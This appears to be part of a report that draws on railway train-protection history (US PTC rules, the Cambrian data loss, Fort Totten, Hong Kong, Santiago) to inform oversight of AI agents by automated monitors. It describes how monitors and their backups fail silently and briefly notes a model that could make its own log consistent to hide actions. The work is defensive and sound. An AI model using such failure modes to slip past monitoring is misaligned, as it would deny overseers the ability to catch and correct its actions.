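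A person who approves an AI agent's commands one by one probably does unofficial work besides blocking dangerous commands. They may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, or remember that a colleague needs a file. A monitor that takes over the approvals is therefore closer to a stand-alone system than to an overlay, even if the developer describes it as an extra safeguard. The developer should compare the monitor's results with what people actually caught, which may be much less than a careful reviewer would have caught.

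### Independent review, changes and revocation

The regulator can require a railroad to pay for an independent assessment. The assessor must have no part in developing the system, and neither the supplier nor its owner may own or control the assessor. The Federal Railroad Administration wanted the railroad to pay because paying would give it more interest in a good analysis and would avoid murky relationships between suppliers and assessors. The assessor isn't completely independent, since the railroad paying for the work also wants approval, but the regulator can reject the choice of assessor and make the railroad repeat the work.

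Assessors may ask for any document, and they choose safety-critical software modules at random to audit. Their final report must list any information that someone refused to provide and give every party's view of each vulnerability. These requirements are also useful for reviewing AI monitors, because an outside reviewer who sees only what the developer has selected can't tell how representative it is.

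Approval applies to a particular version of the system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a railroad can't modify a safety-critical part of a certified system until the regulator approves. The railroad has to describe any new hazards and supply a statement from a qualified person that the modified system will be at least as safe. The regulator then has 45 days to decide, though it can allow an emergency change sooner. For example, according to a Department of Transportation notice, two Florida railroads, Brightline and Florida East Coast, requested amendments on December 5, 2025, the same day an outage of their central servers interrupted PTC.

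This would be hard to apply to AI without changes. A developer may replace the model behind a monitor every few months, so 45 days would be a large part of that model's working life. The supervised model changes too, and a new one may make different mistakes from the last, so the developer may have to retest the monitor even if it hasn't changed. Railroads don't need a new certificate when they hire a driver, because drivers make broadly similar mistakes from one year to the next.

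The rules also require a supplier that learns of a safety-critical failure to promptly tell every other railroad using the product, whether or not they have had the same problem. Each railroad keeps a log of hazards with a limit on how often each may occur, and it must notify the regulator within 15 days of discovering a failure that exceeds the limit. A hazard that nobody predicted exceeds the limit the first time it occurs. AI developers could adopt this rule without much difficulty, since it only requires them to write down beforehand what they expect to go wrong.

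The regulator can reconsider an approval if it finds possible error or fraud, or if experience in service casts doubt on the assumptions behind the safety analysis. The system may stay in use during the review. Afterwards, the regulator can impose conditions, or revoke the approval and order the railroad to stop running trains wherever the law requires PTC. Stopping a large freight railroad would be so disruptive that conditions are probably the more realistic threat.

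### Europe, Britain and Canada

Europe's ETCS levels describe how a train receives its instructions but don't set a standard of proof for each stage. A train with ETCS runs at Level 0 on a line without compatible train control, and at Level NTC where it relies on a country's older national system. At Level 1, beacons between the rails send the train its movement authority as it passes over them, and the lineside signals normally stay in place.

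At Level 2, a control center sends the movement authority by radio, and the railway can remove the lineside signals. The Cambrian line in Wales, where speed limits disappeared in 2017, uses Level 2 without lineside signals. A former Level 3 also let railways remove the trackside equipment that detects trains. Each train then had to confirm that it was complete, because no track circuit would detect a carriage left behind. The 2023 European specifications merged Level 3 into Level 2, so the level number no longer shows whether a line still has independent train detection.

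Britain chose a cheaper system for the rest of its network. British Rail tried out a full automatic protection system in the early 1990s, but the government decided against installing it everywhere because of the cost. Regulations made in 1999 required a simpler train protection and warning system by the start of 2004. Its track transmitters trigger a train's brakes if the train approaches certain red signals too fast or passes them. The system checks speed only at particular points, and a fast train may still travel beyond the safe stopping distance.

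This system was a stopgap until ETCS arrived, but it still protects most of the British network. It gave Britain partial protection about 17 years before US railroads finished installing PTC, which is a strong argument for an imperfect overlay. However, a successful stopgap also weakens the safety argument for replacing it, because it leaves fewer accidents for the better system to prevent.

Canada has proposed four tiers of train control, from equipment that only warns the crew to a full replacement for the existing way of working. A railway could then match the technology to the risk on each line. But a warning does nothing if the crew fail to respond, and in 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada was still calling for automatic enforcement.

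### Beyond the basic overlay

The US requirement may have delayed the next stage of train control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), a fuller communications-based system would improve safety further, let lines carry more trains and reduce fuel use. No US railroad was installing one, partly because it cost more and partly because railroads were struggling to meet the deadlines for the basic version.

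US research has since laid out a path in smaller steps. An enhanced overlay would let a train keep its speed past a caution signal until its braking curve required it to slow down. In the next step, called quasi-moving block, a central computer would give each train exclusive use of a stretch of track and update the limits as trains moved. Track circuits would remain in use to detect broken rails and vehicles that had not reported their position. Full moving block would no longer depend on track circuits to separate trains, so railroads would need another way to find broken rails.

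Each step relies more on the new system and less on the old one, and engineers can study how the new system performs before taking the next step. An AI developer could similarly let a monitor approve reversible actions first, and keep people involved in irreversible ones until the developer had better evidence about how the monitor performs.

### What the delay cost

According to the NTSB (2021), PTC could have prevented 154 of the accidents the board investigated between 1969 and 2019. These accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to NTSB figures cited in *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (DiVito, 2021). This toll is an upper limit on the harm that faster action could have prevented, since nobody could have installed modern PTC in 1970. But simpler automatic train stops already existed, and US railroads had been removing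 them.

The deaths after Congress passed the Act in 2008 are harder to excuse. The NTSB's *Most Wanted List 2015* (2015) describes a derailment in the Bronx in December 2013 that killed four people after the driver fell asleep. A derailment in Philadelphia in 2015 killed eight, and another near Seattle in 2017 killed three. In 2018, four more accidents that PTC should have prevented killed six. In total, at least 21 people died, nine of them after the Act's original deadline.

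It can be unclear whether PTC would have prevented an accident. DiVito reports that the regulator listed a 2018 rear-end collision near Truxton, Arizona, as preventable by PTC. But the head of the agency, Ronald Batory, also cited it as the kind of restricted-speed collision that future versions of PTC should be able to prevent. Installing PTC also carried risks. At Cayce, South Carolina, two Amtrak crew members died in a collision while the signals were off for the installation.

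The economic case for waiting was stronger than it appears from the list of deaths. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that PTC would cost about $880 million a year, roughly 20 times its safety benefits of $45 million a year. That estimate valued each life saved at $6 million. The agency thought the wider benefits could eventually exceed the costs, mainly because more efficient railroads would take freight off the roads. But those benefits depended on further technology, and no US railroad was installing the fuller system in 2018.

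Trials taught railroads and the regulator useful things, such as that one standard design would not work as planned and that permitted speeds could rise as evidence accumulated. But most of the productive testing took place in the 20 years or so before the 2008 Act. Careful staging does not explain the whole delay, because for much of the time the railroads and the regulator thought PTC cost too much.

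AI developers have less reason than railroads to wait before adding a monitor. Software is much cheaper to install than equipment along thousands of miles of track, and a monitor added to existing safeguards can reduce harm while the developer learns how well it works. The case for waiting is stronger before removing human review, because that step requires much more evidence and, if it is a mistake, leaves the monitor without a backup.

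### Whether the rules worked

The 80% reduction is a forecast from a risk assessment that a railroad submits before the system enters service. Certification means that the regulator accepted the railroad's case. Neither the rules nor certification shows that PTC achieved the reduction, which has to be checked against accident records.

Accident totals are also an uncertain guide to PTC's effect. Main-line train collisions fell from 244 in 1975 to four in 2020, according to preliminary data that DiVito reports, but they had already fallen to 19 by 2015, five years before railroads finished installing PTC. Batory credited better training and certification of drivers, stricter operating discipline, smaller crews and the end of an older system of written train orders.

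The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed changes because the existing rules did not adequately cover periods when PTC was not working, including when the system failed to start properly or a railroad had to switch it off for repairs. By then, railroads had been running PTC on every required mile for nearly four years.

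## Accident investigations: when a safety system and its backup failed together

Before a regulator approves a train control system, engineers have to list the ways it could fail and show what protects against each one. Accident investigators sometimes find a failure that no one had listed. The most useful cases for AI monitoring are those in which the railway had a backup that shared the main system's fault or lacked something it needed to take over.

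### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

The clearest case is a failure on the Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury, in England, to the Welsh coast. The lines have used ETCS since 2011, and drivers get their speed limits from a screen in the cab. In October 2017 the coastal section had seven temporary speed limits, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. On the morning of October 20, four trains ran without any of these limits, but nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reconstructs the failure.

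At the Machynlleth control center, the control computer sent each train its movement authority, including the speed limits. A separate server stored the temporary limits entered by signallers (the British term for dispatchers) and passed them to the control computer. Restarting the control computer erased its temporary limits but not its permanent ones, so the server had to send the temporary limits again after every restart.

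Shortly after 11 p.m. on October 19, equipment on a train requested a stretch of track that the train had already released and that was now assigned to another train. The control computer restarted, as it was designed to do when it couldn't resolve a conflict. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. The server should then have reloaded the seven limits, but one of its software processes had stopped since the previous restart, on September 27, probably because it had tried to read a corrupted database, so the server sent no limits.

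The signallers were supposed to catch this kind of error. Before letting trains move, they compared the limits on their screen with a printed list and then clicked a button to unlock the control computer. But the process that had stopped also updated their screen. It sent the screen only changes, so once it stopped, the screen kept showing the limits from before the restart. The screen matched the list, and trains were moving again by about 11:19.

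| What staff could check | After a normal restart | With the process stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Flags marking the limits on the screen | Turn red, disappear, then return in green one by one | All return in green at once |
| Screen against printed list | Match | Match, using old data |
| Unlock button | Works only if the limits are correct | Works anyway |
| Error message | None | Appears briefly when the process stops, in a room where nobody normally works |
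| Limits sent to trains | All seven | None |

Two other processes on the server tested the links to the control computer and to the signallers' screen every half second. Both links were working, but nothing tested the process between the two links.

Three trains ran over the line the next morning, and their drivers reported nothing unusual. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. A person who can see 150 m of track has 18 seconds to cross before a train travelling at 30 km/h arrives, but less than seven at 80 km/h. The driver then reported that the information on the cab screen was wrong, and a technician found that none of the limits were reaching the trains.

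Drivers were supposed to learn the temporary limits from weekly notices and report any that were missing from the cab screen. The investigators did not establish why three drivers said nothing or why the fourth spoke up. RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the displayed speed that it may override what they remember from the notices. On lines with ordinary signals, trackside signs would have reminded them, but the Cambrian line had none, so a driver had to trust memory over the screen. The limit that the fourth train broke had been in force since 2014, and that driver probably knew it well.

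### How the designer, client and assessor missed the flaw

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the control computer to SIL 4, the strictest level, but the server only to SIL 2. The signallers' check was meant to compensate for the server's lower level, but it could do so only if the information on their screen came by a different path from the one that loaded the limits.

Nobody wrote that condition down. Ansaldo's engineers in France prepared the requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. The requirements called for the screen to show the limits actually in force but didn't call for separate data paths, so the Spanish team probably never knew it needed to provide them. Ansaldo recognized in its hazard analysis that the screen had to match the control computer, but the test assigned to this requirement didn't check what would happen if part of the server's software stopped.

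Network Rail, which owns the line and was Ansaldo's client, countersigned the server's safety report. It had little experience with ETCS and had hired people who knew more. But neither the review groups it set up nor the independent assessor was responsible for examining the server's detailed requirements.

That assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came closest to finding the problem. The Welsh server was based on one for a French high-speed line, and the assessor objected that it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. It put this objection in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that the French railway had not required a safety case for the server, and sent the railway's own review of the whole signaling system instead. The review had raised five issues about the server, and the project had since closed all of them. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this reply and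 closed its objection.

But the French system was still changing. On that line, track maintenance staff managed the temporary limits from a separate building, so signallers would have had to ask them to check the limits after a restart. To avoid this, engineers moved the temporary limits into memory that survived a restart. The change also removed the danger, although the engineers didn't know about the flaw. The French line therefore opened without the flaw, which remained on the Welsh line.

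Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were already checking their screen. It therefore left the weaker memory in place, relying on a check that the flaw would disable.

Three organizations reviewed the server, but the client and the assessor worked mainly from the supplier's documents, which left out the flaw. Their reviews therefore added little independent information. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, described digital systems as collections of "black boxes" and questioned whether anyone knows how they will interact once connected. An outside reviewer of an AI monitor would learn more by choosing a component and making it fail than by reading the developer's safety report.

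### The lost logs, and the repair

Staff lost some of the best evidence while trying to get trains running normally. The technician deleted the server's database on the advice of an Ansaldo engineer, and further activity overwrote the server's event log. Neither Network Rail nor Ansaldo had told staff what to save. They kept a log from the maintenance system, but had never found the other records useful before.

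As a result, the investigators could identify the corrupted database only as the probable trigger. Few of the original design records had survived either. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, had to build a replica of the system in France and work out from the software how it operated. When engineers stopped the one process, the replica failed just as the real system had. They found no other fault that fitted the evidence, but they couldn't rule out an unknown software error or electrical interference.

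Developers will have the same urge to restart a misbehaving agent and clear its working files. The evidence they would need afterwards includes exactly what the monitor received, what it output, and which versions of both models were running. Someone has to arrange to keep this evidence before anything goes wrong, because the people restoring service will have other priorities.

After the incident, staff re-entered the limits by hand and ran a test train after each restart. They later switched to restarting a second time and then checking the limits with a separate data logger. The permanent repair took much longer. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reported for the rail regulator that the Cambrian computer had stored temporary limits in permanent memory since May 2022. The French project had made essentially the same change years earlier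 for convenience. Network Rail tested the new version but based its safety case mainly on how the supplier had developed the software.

An AI developer could easily build the Cambrian flaw into a monitor. For example, one logging service might both copy an agent's commands to the monitor and update the dashboard that a person uses to check that monitoring is working. If the service stalls, the monitor has nothing to flag and the dashboard may keep showing its last healthy reading. The developer can ask whether the human reviewer would then see anything that did not come from the monitor or the supervised model. The Cambrian signallers had an independent printed list, but they could compare it only with a screen that depended on the failed server.

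The driver of the test train drove slowly along the line and confirmed that each speed limit appeared in the cab, which tested the whole chain from the server to the train. A developer can test an AI monitor in the same way, by regularly sending a harmless command that the monitor should always block and confirming that the software blocks it.

### An undetected train in Washington

On June 22, 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that the control system had stopped detecting the stationary train and was still commanding the moving train to go 55 mph when they collided.

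Metrorail detected trains with track circuits. Each had a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, and a missing signal meant the track was occupied. Five days before the accident, a crew replaced part of a 738-foot circuit and had to increase the transmitter's power to make the circuit work. At the higher power, the transmitter produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment rack instead of the rails. The receiver treated this as the real signal, so the track looked empty even with a train on it.

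Over the next five days, the system failed to detect nearly every train at that spot. It sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, and a train that received no command braked automatically. Most trains were moving fast enough to coast into the next circuit, where the system detected them again. On June 22, one operator was driving manually behind another train, at about 25 mph where the system allowed 45. The fail-safe braking stopped this train entirely inside the faulty circuit, where the system could not detect it and so would not hold back the train behind.

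Controllers downtown had screens showing every train, but the screens used data from the same track circuits. The software raised an alarm when a circuit's readings made no sense, but it raised about 8,000 of these a week, or one every 76 seconds. Most came from about 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits. Metrorail had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds.

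Faulty circuits also created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week on the screens. To clear them, the software removed any train whose signals had been missing for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm, so it could also remove a real train. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the danger in time.

The crew that replaced the part saw the circuit flickering between occupied and empty. The crew leader reported this to the maintenance center, which opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the crash. The leader remembered watching the circuit detect the first train of the morning, but the recorded data show that it failed to detect that train.

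Metrorail also had a warning four years earlier, in June 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two trains in one evening. The operators of the trains behind could see the danger through the windshield, without relying on the circuit. They braked and stopped, by their own estimates, about 50 feet and 20 feet short. At Fort Totten, a curve and a fence hid the stationary train, and by the time the operator pressed the emergency brake, there wasn't enough distance left to stop.

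After the 2005 incidents, engineers wrote a new procedure that tested the middle of each circuit, where the fault could go unnoticed, as well as the end. They also wrote a program that searched past data for impossible movements, such as a train clearing one circuit less than three seconds after entering the next. None of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about the new procedure. Managers believed staff were running the program every month, but Metrorail had no records of those runs. The NTSB included both the faulty equipment and the failure to adopt the procedure across the system in the accident's probable cause.

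The program is worth copying because it used the same data as the control system but looked for contradictions over time. Software could similarly search an agent's log for a script that the agent ran but apparently never wrote or downloaded. This wouldn't work as well against a model that could make its log consistent, a problem that doesn't arise with track circuits.

A reviewer who sees only the agent's log is like a controller who sees only the Metrorail screen. Looking directly at the affected files, database or bank account is like looking through the windshield. A developer should ask whether the reviewer can do this before the action takes effect, and whether the reviewer would have any reason to do it after a thousand false alarms that day.

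### A standby computer in Hong Kong

In Wales and Washington, the backups failed because they shared information with the main safety systems. Engineers in Hong Kong tried to avoid this problem by withholding some information from a backup, but the backup failed to recreate that information and two trains collided.

At 2:44 a.m. on March 18, 2019, the railway operator MTR was testing a new signaling system on the Tsuen Wan line while the line was closed to passengers. A train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit another that was leaving at 31 km/h over a crossover, a short piece of track connecting two lines. Both drivers went to the hospital and left the same day. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, the government's technical regulator, published its investigation as *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

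The new system had three computers for each zone of the line. The second kept an exact copy of the first's data so that it could take over at once. Because an exact copy would include any bad data, the designers withheld six kinds of data from the third computer so that one error wouldn't disable all three. The withheld data included the data used to prevent two trains from entering the same crossover. If the third computer took control, it had to rebuild the missing data from trackside equipment and its own database.

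In July 2017, a programmer made an error while changing the software, and the third computer never ran the step that rebuilt the crossover data. The error had no effect while either of the other two computers was in charge. On the night of the collision, staff simulated a failure of both those computers, with 34 trains on the line. The third computer took over with no record that the crossover was a place where trains could conflict, and it let the two trains that collided enter.

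The design documents did not mention that the third computer would lack the crossover data, so later checks didn't look for the omission. The contractor's risk assessment didn't fully cover the third computer, which was not part of the supplier's standard product. The contractor also hadn't fully simulated what would happen to conflicting routes when the third computer took control. EMSD said a comprehensive simulation might have found the error. Its consultants thought an independent software audit, which had fallen behind schedule, might have missed it.

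Unlike the assessor in Wales, the independent assessor in Hong Kong gave clear warnings. It raised concerns in October 2018. On February 6, 2019, it told MTR that it did not believe the system fully met international standards and that the likelihood of an unsafe event was unacceptably high. It repeated these concerns on March 5, less than two weeks before the collision.

MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests with trains. Nobody clearly advised MTR to stop. One of the regulator's consultants found that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission to hold the drills.

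Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post that MTR blamed its contractor, Thales, for three errors in the 2017 software change. The regulator, EMSD (2019), agreed that the programming error was the cause but also warned MTR against relying too much on its contractor. Both points seem fair, because MTR couldn't have been expected to find one error in the supplier's code, but it had a written warning about how the supplier was developing it.

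AI developers may have good reasons to give a backup monitor less information than the main one, just as Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its monitor. But with too little information, the backup may not detect that another agent is changing the same database. If the main monitor fails and the backup takes over, the person on duty may have no other way to find out about the other agent. In Hong Kong, one driver pressed the emergency stop button, but too late. A consultant concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the controllers or drivers to do more.

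The drill was a sensible idea, because a fault in a standby system can stay hidden until the standby takes control. Software developers can run such drills far more safely by switching off the main monitor in a copy of the system and testing the backup on known bad actions.

### Santiago de Compostela and the end of the protected line

On July 24, 2013, an express train derailed on a curve outside Santiago de Compostela, in northwestern Spain, killing about 80 people. It had entered the curve at about 180 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The driver had independent information but still took the curve too fast, having been on the phone with the conductor and lost track of the train's position. Spain's railway accident commission concluded in 2014 that the cause was excessive speed, that the driver had not followed the published limits, and that the call had contributed.

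ETCS on the new high-speed line ended a few kilometers before the curve, and the train operator had switched it off on this type of train because of reliability problems. The train was therefore using an older Spanish system, which could stop a train that passed a red signal but did not enforce the lower speed limit for the curve. The driver was the only safeguard where the train had to slow by more than half. After the accident, the railway installed equipment to enforce the limit there.

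Unlike the other three cases, this one was a gap in coverage. The driver knew the route and had a timetable that listed the speed limits, and neither depended on the protection system. But the driver was distracted, and nothing alerted them to brake.

An AI agent crosses a similar boundary when it leaves a sandbox for a live system, or starts using a tool whose effects the monitor can't read. A human reviewer may be able to see those effects directly but may not know that the monitor has stopped covering them. Software can make the change hard to miss by pausing the agent at the boundary until the reviewer responds.

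### What accident reports cannot measure

These cases show that a backup can fail in the ways described, so developers can test for those specific faults. Developers can't use the cases to estimate how often such faults occur, because investigators write reports about failures and rarely about normal operation.

The Cambrian case gives only a rough estimate of how often a restart loses speed limits, because it includes just one known failure. The control computer restarted at least ten times a year, so it had probably restarted 65 times or more between March 2011 and October 2017. One known loss in 65 restarts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 8% for the failure rate. This interval assumes that the restarts are a fair sample, but they are being counted only because one of them went wrong.

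After an accident, investigators can learn how common a fault is by searching for it elsewhere. In late 2009, Metrorail technicians tested 1,482 track circuits and found stray signals reaching the receiver, as at Fort Totten, in 82 of them. In eight, or about one in 185 of the circuits tested, the signal was strong enough to need correction. Nobody could have worked out that rate from the crash alone. AI developers can do this kind of search more easily, by rerunning a monitor on stored actions after each failure to see how many similar actions it missed.

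Hindsight also makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. The Fort Totten work order was one of many, and the assessor in Wales had no particular reason to suspect the server's software. A report that lists every check that could have caught a fault may lead readers to think that any one of them would have caught it.

The choice of investigator can affect the findings too. The European Railway Agency later criticized the Spanish commission's inquiry for not being independent enough and for focusing too much on the driver. An AI developer that investigates its own monitor has a similar conflict of interest and usually controls all the records.

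Successful backups leave much less evidence than failed ones. At Rosslyn, human operators prevented two collisions in one evening, but the NTSB examined the incident in detail only after nine people had died at Fort Totten.

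## Operating records: train protection switched off, failed or relied on too much

Most failures of train protection don't cause an accident. When a locomotive's computer stops working or a server goes down, the railroad has to decide whether trains can keep moving without it. US records show roughly how often this happens and what railroads do in the meantime. They also point to a different problem, which is crews relying on working equipment for something it can't do.

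### Speed limits after a failure on the road

Railways prepare for these failures with degraded modes, which are defined ways of continuing under tighter limits when part of the safety system is not working. The US limits for a train that loses PTC after leaving its first terminal are in eCFR's *§ 236.1029 PTC system use and failures*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations. The permitted speed depends on what still protects the train:

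| Protection that remains | Type of train | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Block signals | Most freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Freight carrying materials that are poisonous to inhale | 40 mph |
| No block signals | Most trains | 40 mph |
| No block signals | Trains carrying materials that are poisonous to inhale | 30 mph |

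Block signals show the driver whether the track ahead is clear. Cab signals show similar information inside the cab, and automatic train control applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond to it. Some lines send crews their instructions only through positive train control (PTC). A train that loses PTC on these lines must keep to restricted speed until the railroad has cleared all other traffic from the track ahead.

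A passenger train at 59 mph needs about 44% less distance to stop than the same train at 79 mph. But on many of these trains, nothing enforces the 59 mph limit because the equipment that would have done so has failed.

If the fault is in the train's own equipment, the train may go only as far as the next place ahead that the railroad has designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. Without this limit, a railroad could run a defective locomotive for weeks at 49 mph. The limit doesn't apply when the fault is in a server or beside the track, since repairing the locomotive wouldn't help.

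ETCS has several modes that divide the work differently between the driver and the computer. In Full Supervision, the computer has a complete movement authority and enforces it. In On Sight mode, the train may enter track that another train occupies. The computer still enforces a maximum speed, 30 km/h unless the country has set another, but the driver has to watch for obstacles. The driver must acknowledge the change of mode, or the computer brakes the train.

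In Staff Responsible mode, the computer has no movement authority to enforce. A train may run in this mode when it has just started up and the control center doesn't yet have its position, or when trackside equipment has failed. The driver follows the signaller's instructions, and the computer enforces little more than a speed limit, normally 40 km/h. If staff isolate the onboard equipment, it can no longer apply the brakes.

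A train in Staff Responsible mode is therefore slower than most US trains that have lost PTC, and a computer still enforces its speed limit. The comparison makes ETCS look slightly better than it is, because this mode needs working equipment on the train. When that equipment breaks, a European railway also has to rely on the driver and whatever older protection remains.

### Trains that could not leave

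The US rule is stricter when a train's PTC fails to start up before departure. Railroads now generally have to hold the train, because a temporary provision that let it leave under speed limits expired at the end of 2022. If PTC fails after departure, a passenger train can continue at up to 59 mph. The difference makes some sense, because a train between stations still has to be moved, while one in a station is already safe.

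In 2023, PTC failed to start up on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or roughly three trains a day, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). At least eight system-level outages also affected multiple trains. That count comes from voluntary reports, so the true number may be higher. Two commuter railroads told the regulator that their recent outages lasted about two hours.

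In October 2024, the regulator proposed letting trains keep running during a system-level outage. For the first 24 hours, they could run under the limits that apply to failures en route. After that, they would be held to restricted speed, which the regulator hoped would push railroads and their suppliers to make repairs quickly. The proposal would not apply to a single train with a fault of its own. Several commuter railroads liked the two stages because they could get passengers home on the first day and warn them about the next.

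Rail unions accepted the aim of keeping trains running but worried that more flexibility would weaken safety or delay repairs. They had already fought a request from five freight railroads to write their own outage procedures into their safety plans. In *Labor Opposes Railroads' Attempt to Curtail Regulatory Process* (2024), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 37 unions, accused the railroads of confusing ordinary outages with emergencies such as cyberattacks. By the railroads' own count, unplanned outages across four large railroads totaled just over two and a half days in 2023. The federation wanted the regulator to set the conditions through a formal rule, with full public scrutiny.

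The regulator denied the five railroads' request, according to *AAR ASLRRA Comment on PTC Systems NPRM* (2025), a joint filing from the Association of American Railroads and a trade group for smaller railroads, the American Short Line and Regional Railroad Association. Both groups supported relief during outages but objected to restricted speed after 24 hours, which they said would amount to shutting down the railroad. One large railroad had calculated that even the ordinary failure limits would increase transit times by about 25%. The associations also asked why a speed safe enough for the first 24 hours would not be safe enough afterwards.

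One reason to limit how long trains can run unprotected is that risk accumulates. If each unprotected train has the same small chance of an accident, ten days of them will produce ten times as many expected accidents as one day. But the regulator presented the 24-hour limit as a balance between service and repairs, not as the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. The railroads were right that this made the choice of 24 hours look somewhat arbitrary.

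The Federal Railroad Administration extended the comment period on the proposal in December 2024, but on July 8, 2026 the regulations still contained the expired provision instead of the proposed one. In the meantime, the agency decides case by case whether railroads may run without PTC. When the Florida servers failed on December 5, 2025, it let the two railroads run without PTC until just before midnight on December 8, under speed limits and other restrictions. Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025) invited the public to comment by December 19, eleven days after the permission ended.

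Railroads also switch PTC off deliberately, for example to upgrade a server. The regulator knew of no accidents linked to these planned outages between 2022 and early 2024. It expected about 15 requests a year, and its estimates imply that about 5,230 trains would run during the outages. Even if none of those trains had an accident, the 3/n rule for tests without a failure would only show that the accident rate was probably below one in 1,700 trains. A railroad with a rate anywhere near that would be extremely dangerous, so the lack of known accidents is weak evidence that running without PTC is safe enough.

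### Unnecessary stops and lost protection

PTC can also fail by stopping a train that was in no danger. *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this happens 182.7 times per million train-miles, or about once every 5,500 miles. The estimate comes from a model of four railroads' operations that used their help-desk records from parts of 2018 to 2020. At that rate, a crew that covered 150 miles a shift would have an unnecessary stop about every 36 shifts.

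The figure ranged from 126 at the best railroad to 464 at the worst, which had problems with one of its onboard interfaces. An older industry goal was no more than one false enforcement per million train-miles, but it isn't directly comparable with the newer figure of 183 because it used a narrower definition. The newer figure includes, for example, trains that have to stop because a trackside unit isn't communicating.

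All PTC problems combined reduced average train speed by only about 0.05 mph, or 0.2%. Mistakes in operating the system caused more delay than any other type of problem, while onboard software caused the most unnecessary stops.

The study's four performance measures don't count necessary stops, so they can't show what share of PTC's interventions are false alarms. If serious driver errors are rare, most of the stops crews experience may be unnecessary, which could affect how they treat the system.

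The study also estimated that PTC was active 99.79% of the time on trains running where railroads had implemented it. An earlier phase of the research had estimated about 95%. Faulty onboard hardware caused the largest share of the time without PTC, because crews usually can't repair it on the way and have to continue without protection. Software faults were often quick to clear.

Being unprotected for 0.21% of the time sounds negligible, but its importance depends on how well PTC works the rest of the time. Suppose PTC misses a share m of dangerous errors while it is active, and is inactive for a share u of the time. If drivers make errors at the same rate throughout, the remaining risk, as a share of the risk without PTC, is:

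remaining risk = (1 − u) × m + u

With u = 0.0021, outages contribute only about 1% of the remaining risk if PTC misses 20% of errors (m = 0.2), the most that the approval rules allow for a non-vital overlay. They contribute about 17% if PTC misses 1% of errors, and about two-thirds if it misses 0.1%. As a protection system improves, more of the remaining risk depends on the rules for running without it.

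The estimates are rough because help-desk staff recorded many events in free text, the railroads classified them differently, and at one railroad nobody could assign a cause to more than 30% of events in early 2020. Vieira and colleagues considered the data good enough for comparing broad types of failure but not for reliably planning improvements. Railroads have since had several more years to fix early faults.

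Crews could sometimes defeat PTC as well. In May 2021, five months after railroads finished installing it, a Federal Railroad Administration specialist watched a driver in a test use a brake valve to prevent PTC from stopping a speeding freight train. The agency's *Positive Train Control Interface Design Issue* (2021) warned that the weakness mainly affected older locomotives with mechanical brakes, and told railroads to check their fleets. Disabling PTC this way was already illegal. Certification had not caught the weakness, which was in the connection between the new system and old brakes.

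### Seven collisions at restricted speed

PTC has a setting called Restricted Mode for trains that must run at restricted speed, for example because another train may be on the track ahead. In many systems it enforces only the upper limit, normally 20 mph. The crew still have to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see.

In September 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) warned that some crews were treating the enforced limit as if it were the safe speed. It listed seven recent collisions that appeared to involve breaches of restricted speed rules or the related signals:

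| Date | Speed at collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2024 | 12 mph | A freight train collided with a helper train, used to assist other trains; nothing derailed |
| March 2, 2024 | 13 mph | A train hit a standing train, and a third train hit the derailed cars |
| December 6, 2024 | 20 mph | 18 freight cars derailed |
| December 23, 2024 | 30 mph | Four locomotives and four freight cars derailed |
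| December 19, 2025 | 17 mph | Passenger equipment derailed, injuring passengers and crew |
| January 30, 2026 | 27 mph | A train hit a standing train |
| May 18, 2026 | 13 mph | Six freight cars derailed |

Five of the trains were travelling at 20 mph or less when they collided. Some may have been going faster before the crew braked, but a train can obey the 20 mph limit throughout and still be going much too fast. If the crew can see a distance s and the train decelerates at a rate a, it can stop within half of s only if its speed v satisfies:

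v ≤ √(a × s)

For a freight train that decelerates at 0.2 m/s², ignoring the time the brakes take to build up, 20 mph is safe when the crew can see 400 m. If a curve reduces the view to 100 m, the safe speed falls to 10 mph, but PTC still allows 20 mph. At that speed the train needs 200 m to stop, so a crew that saw a standing train 100 m ahead and braked immediately would hit it at about 14 mph.

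Restricted Mode can't detect standing equipment or a wrongly set switch, and the 20 mph limit doesn't adjust for a heavy train or for rails covered in frost or wet leaves. The crew have to allow for all of these, and the regulator stressed that restricted speed is "not merely a numeric speed cap".

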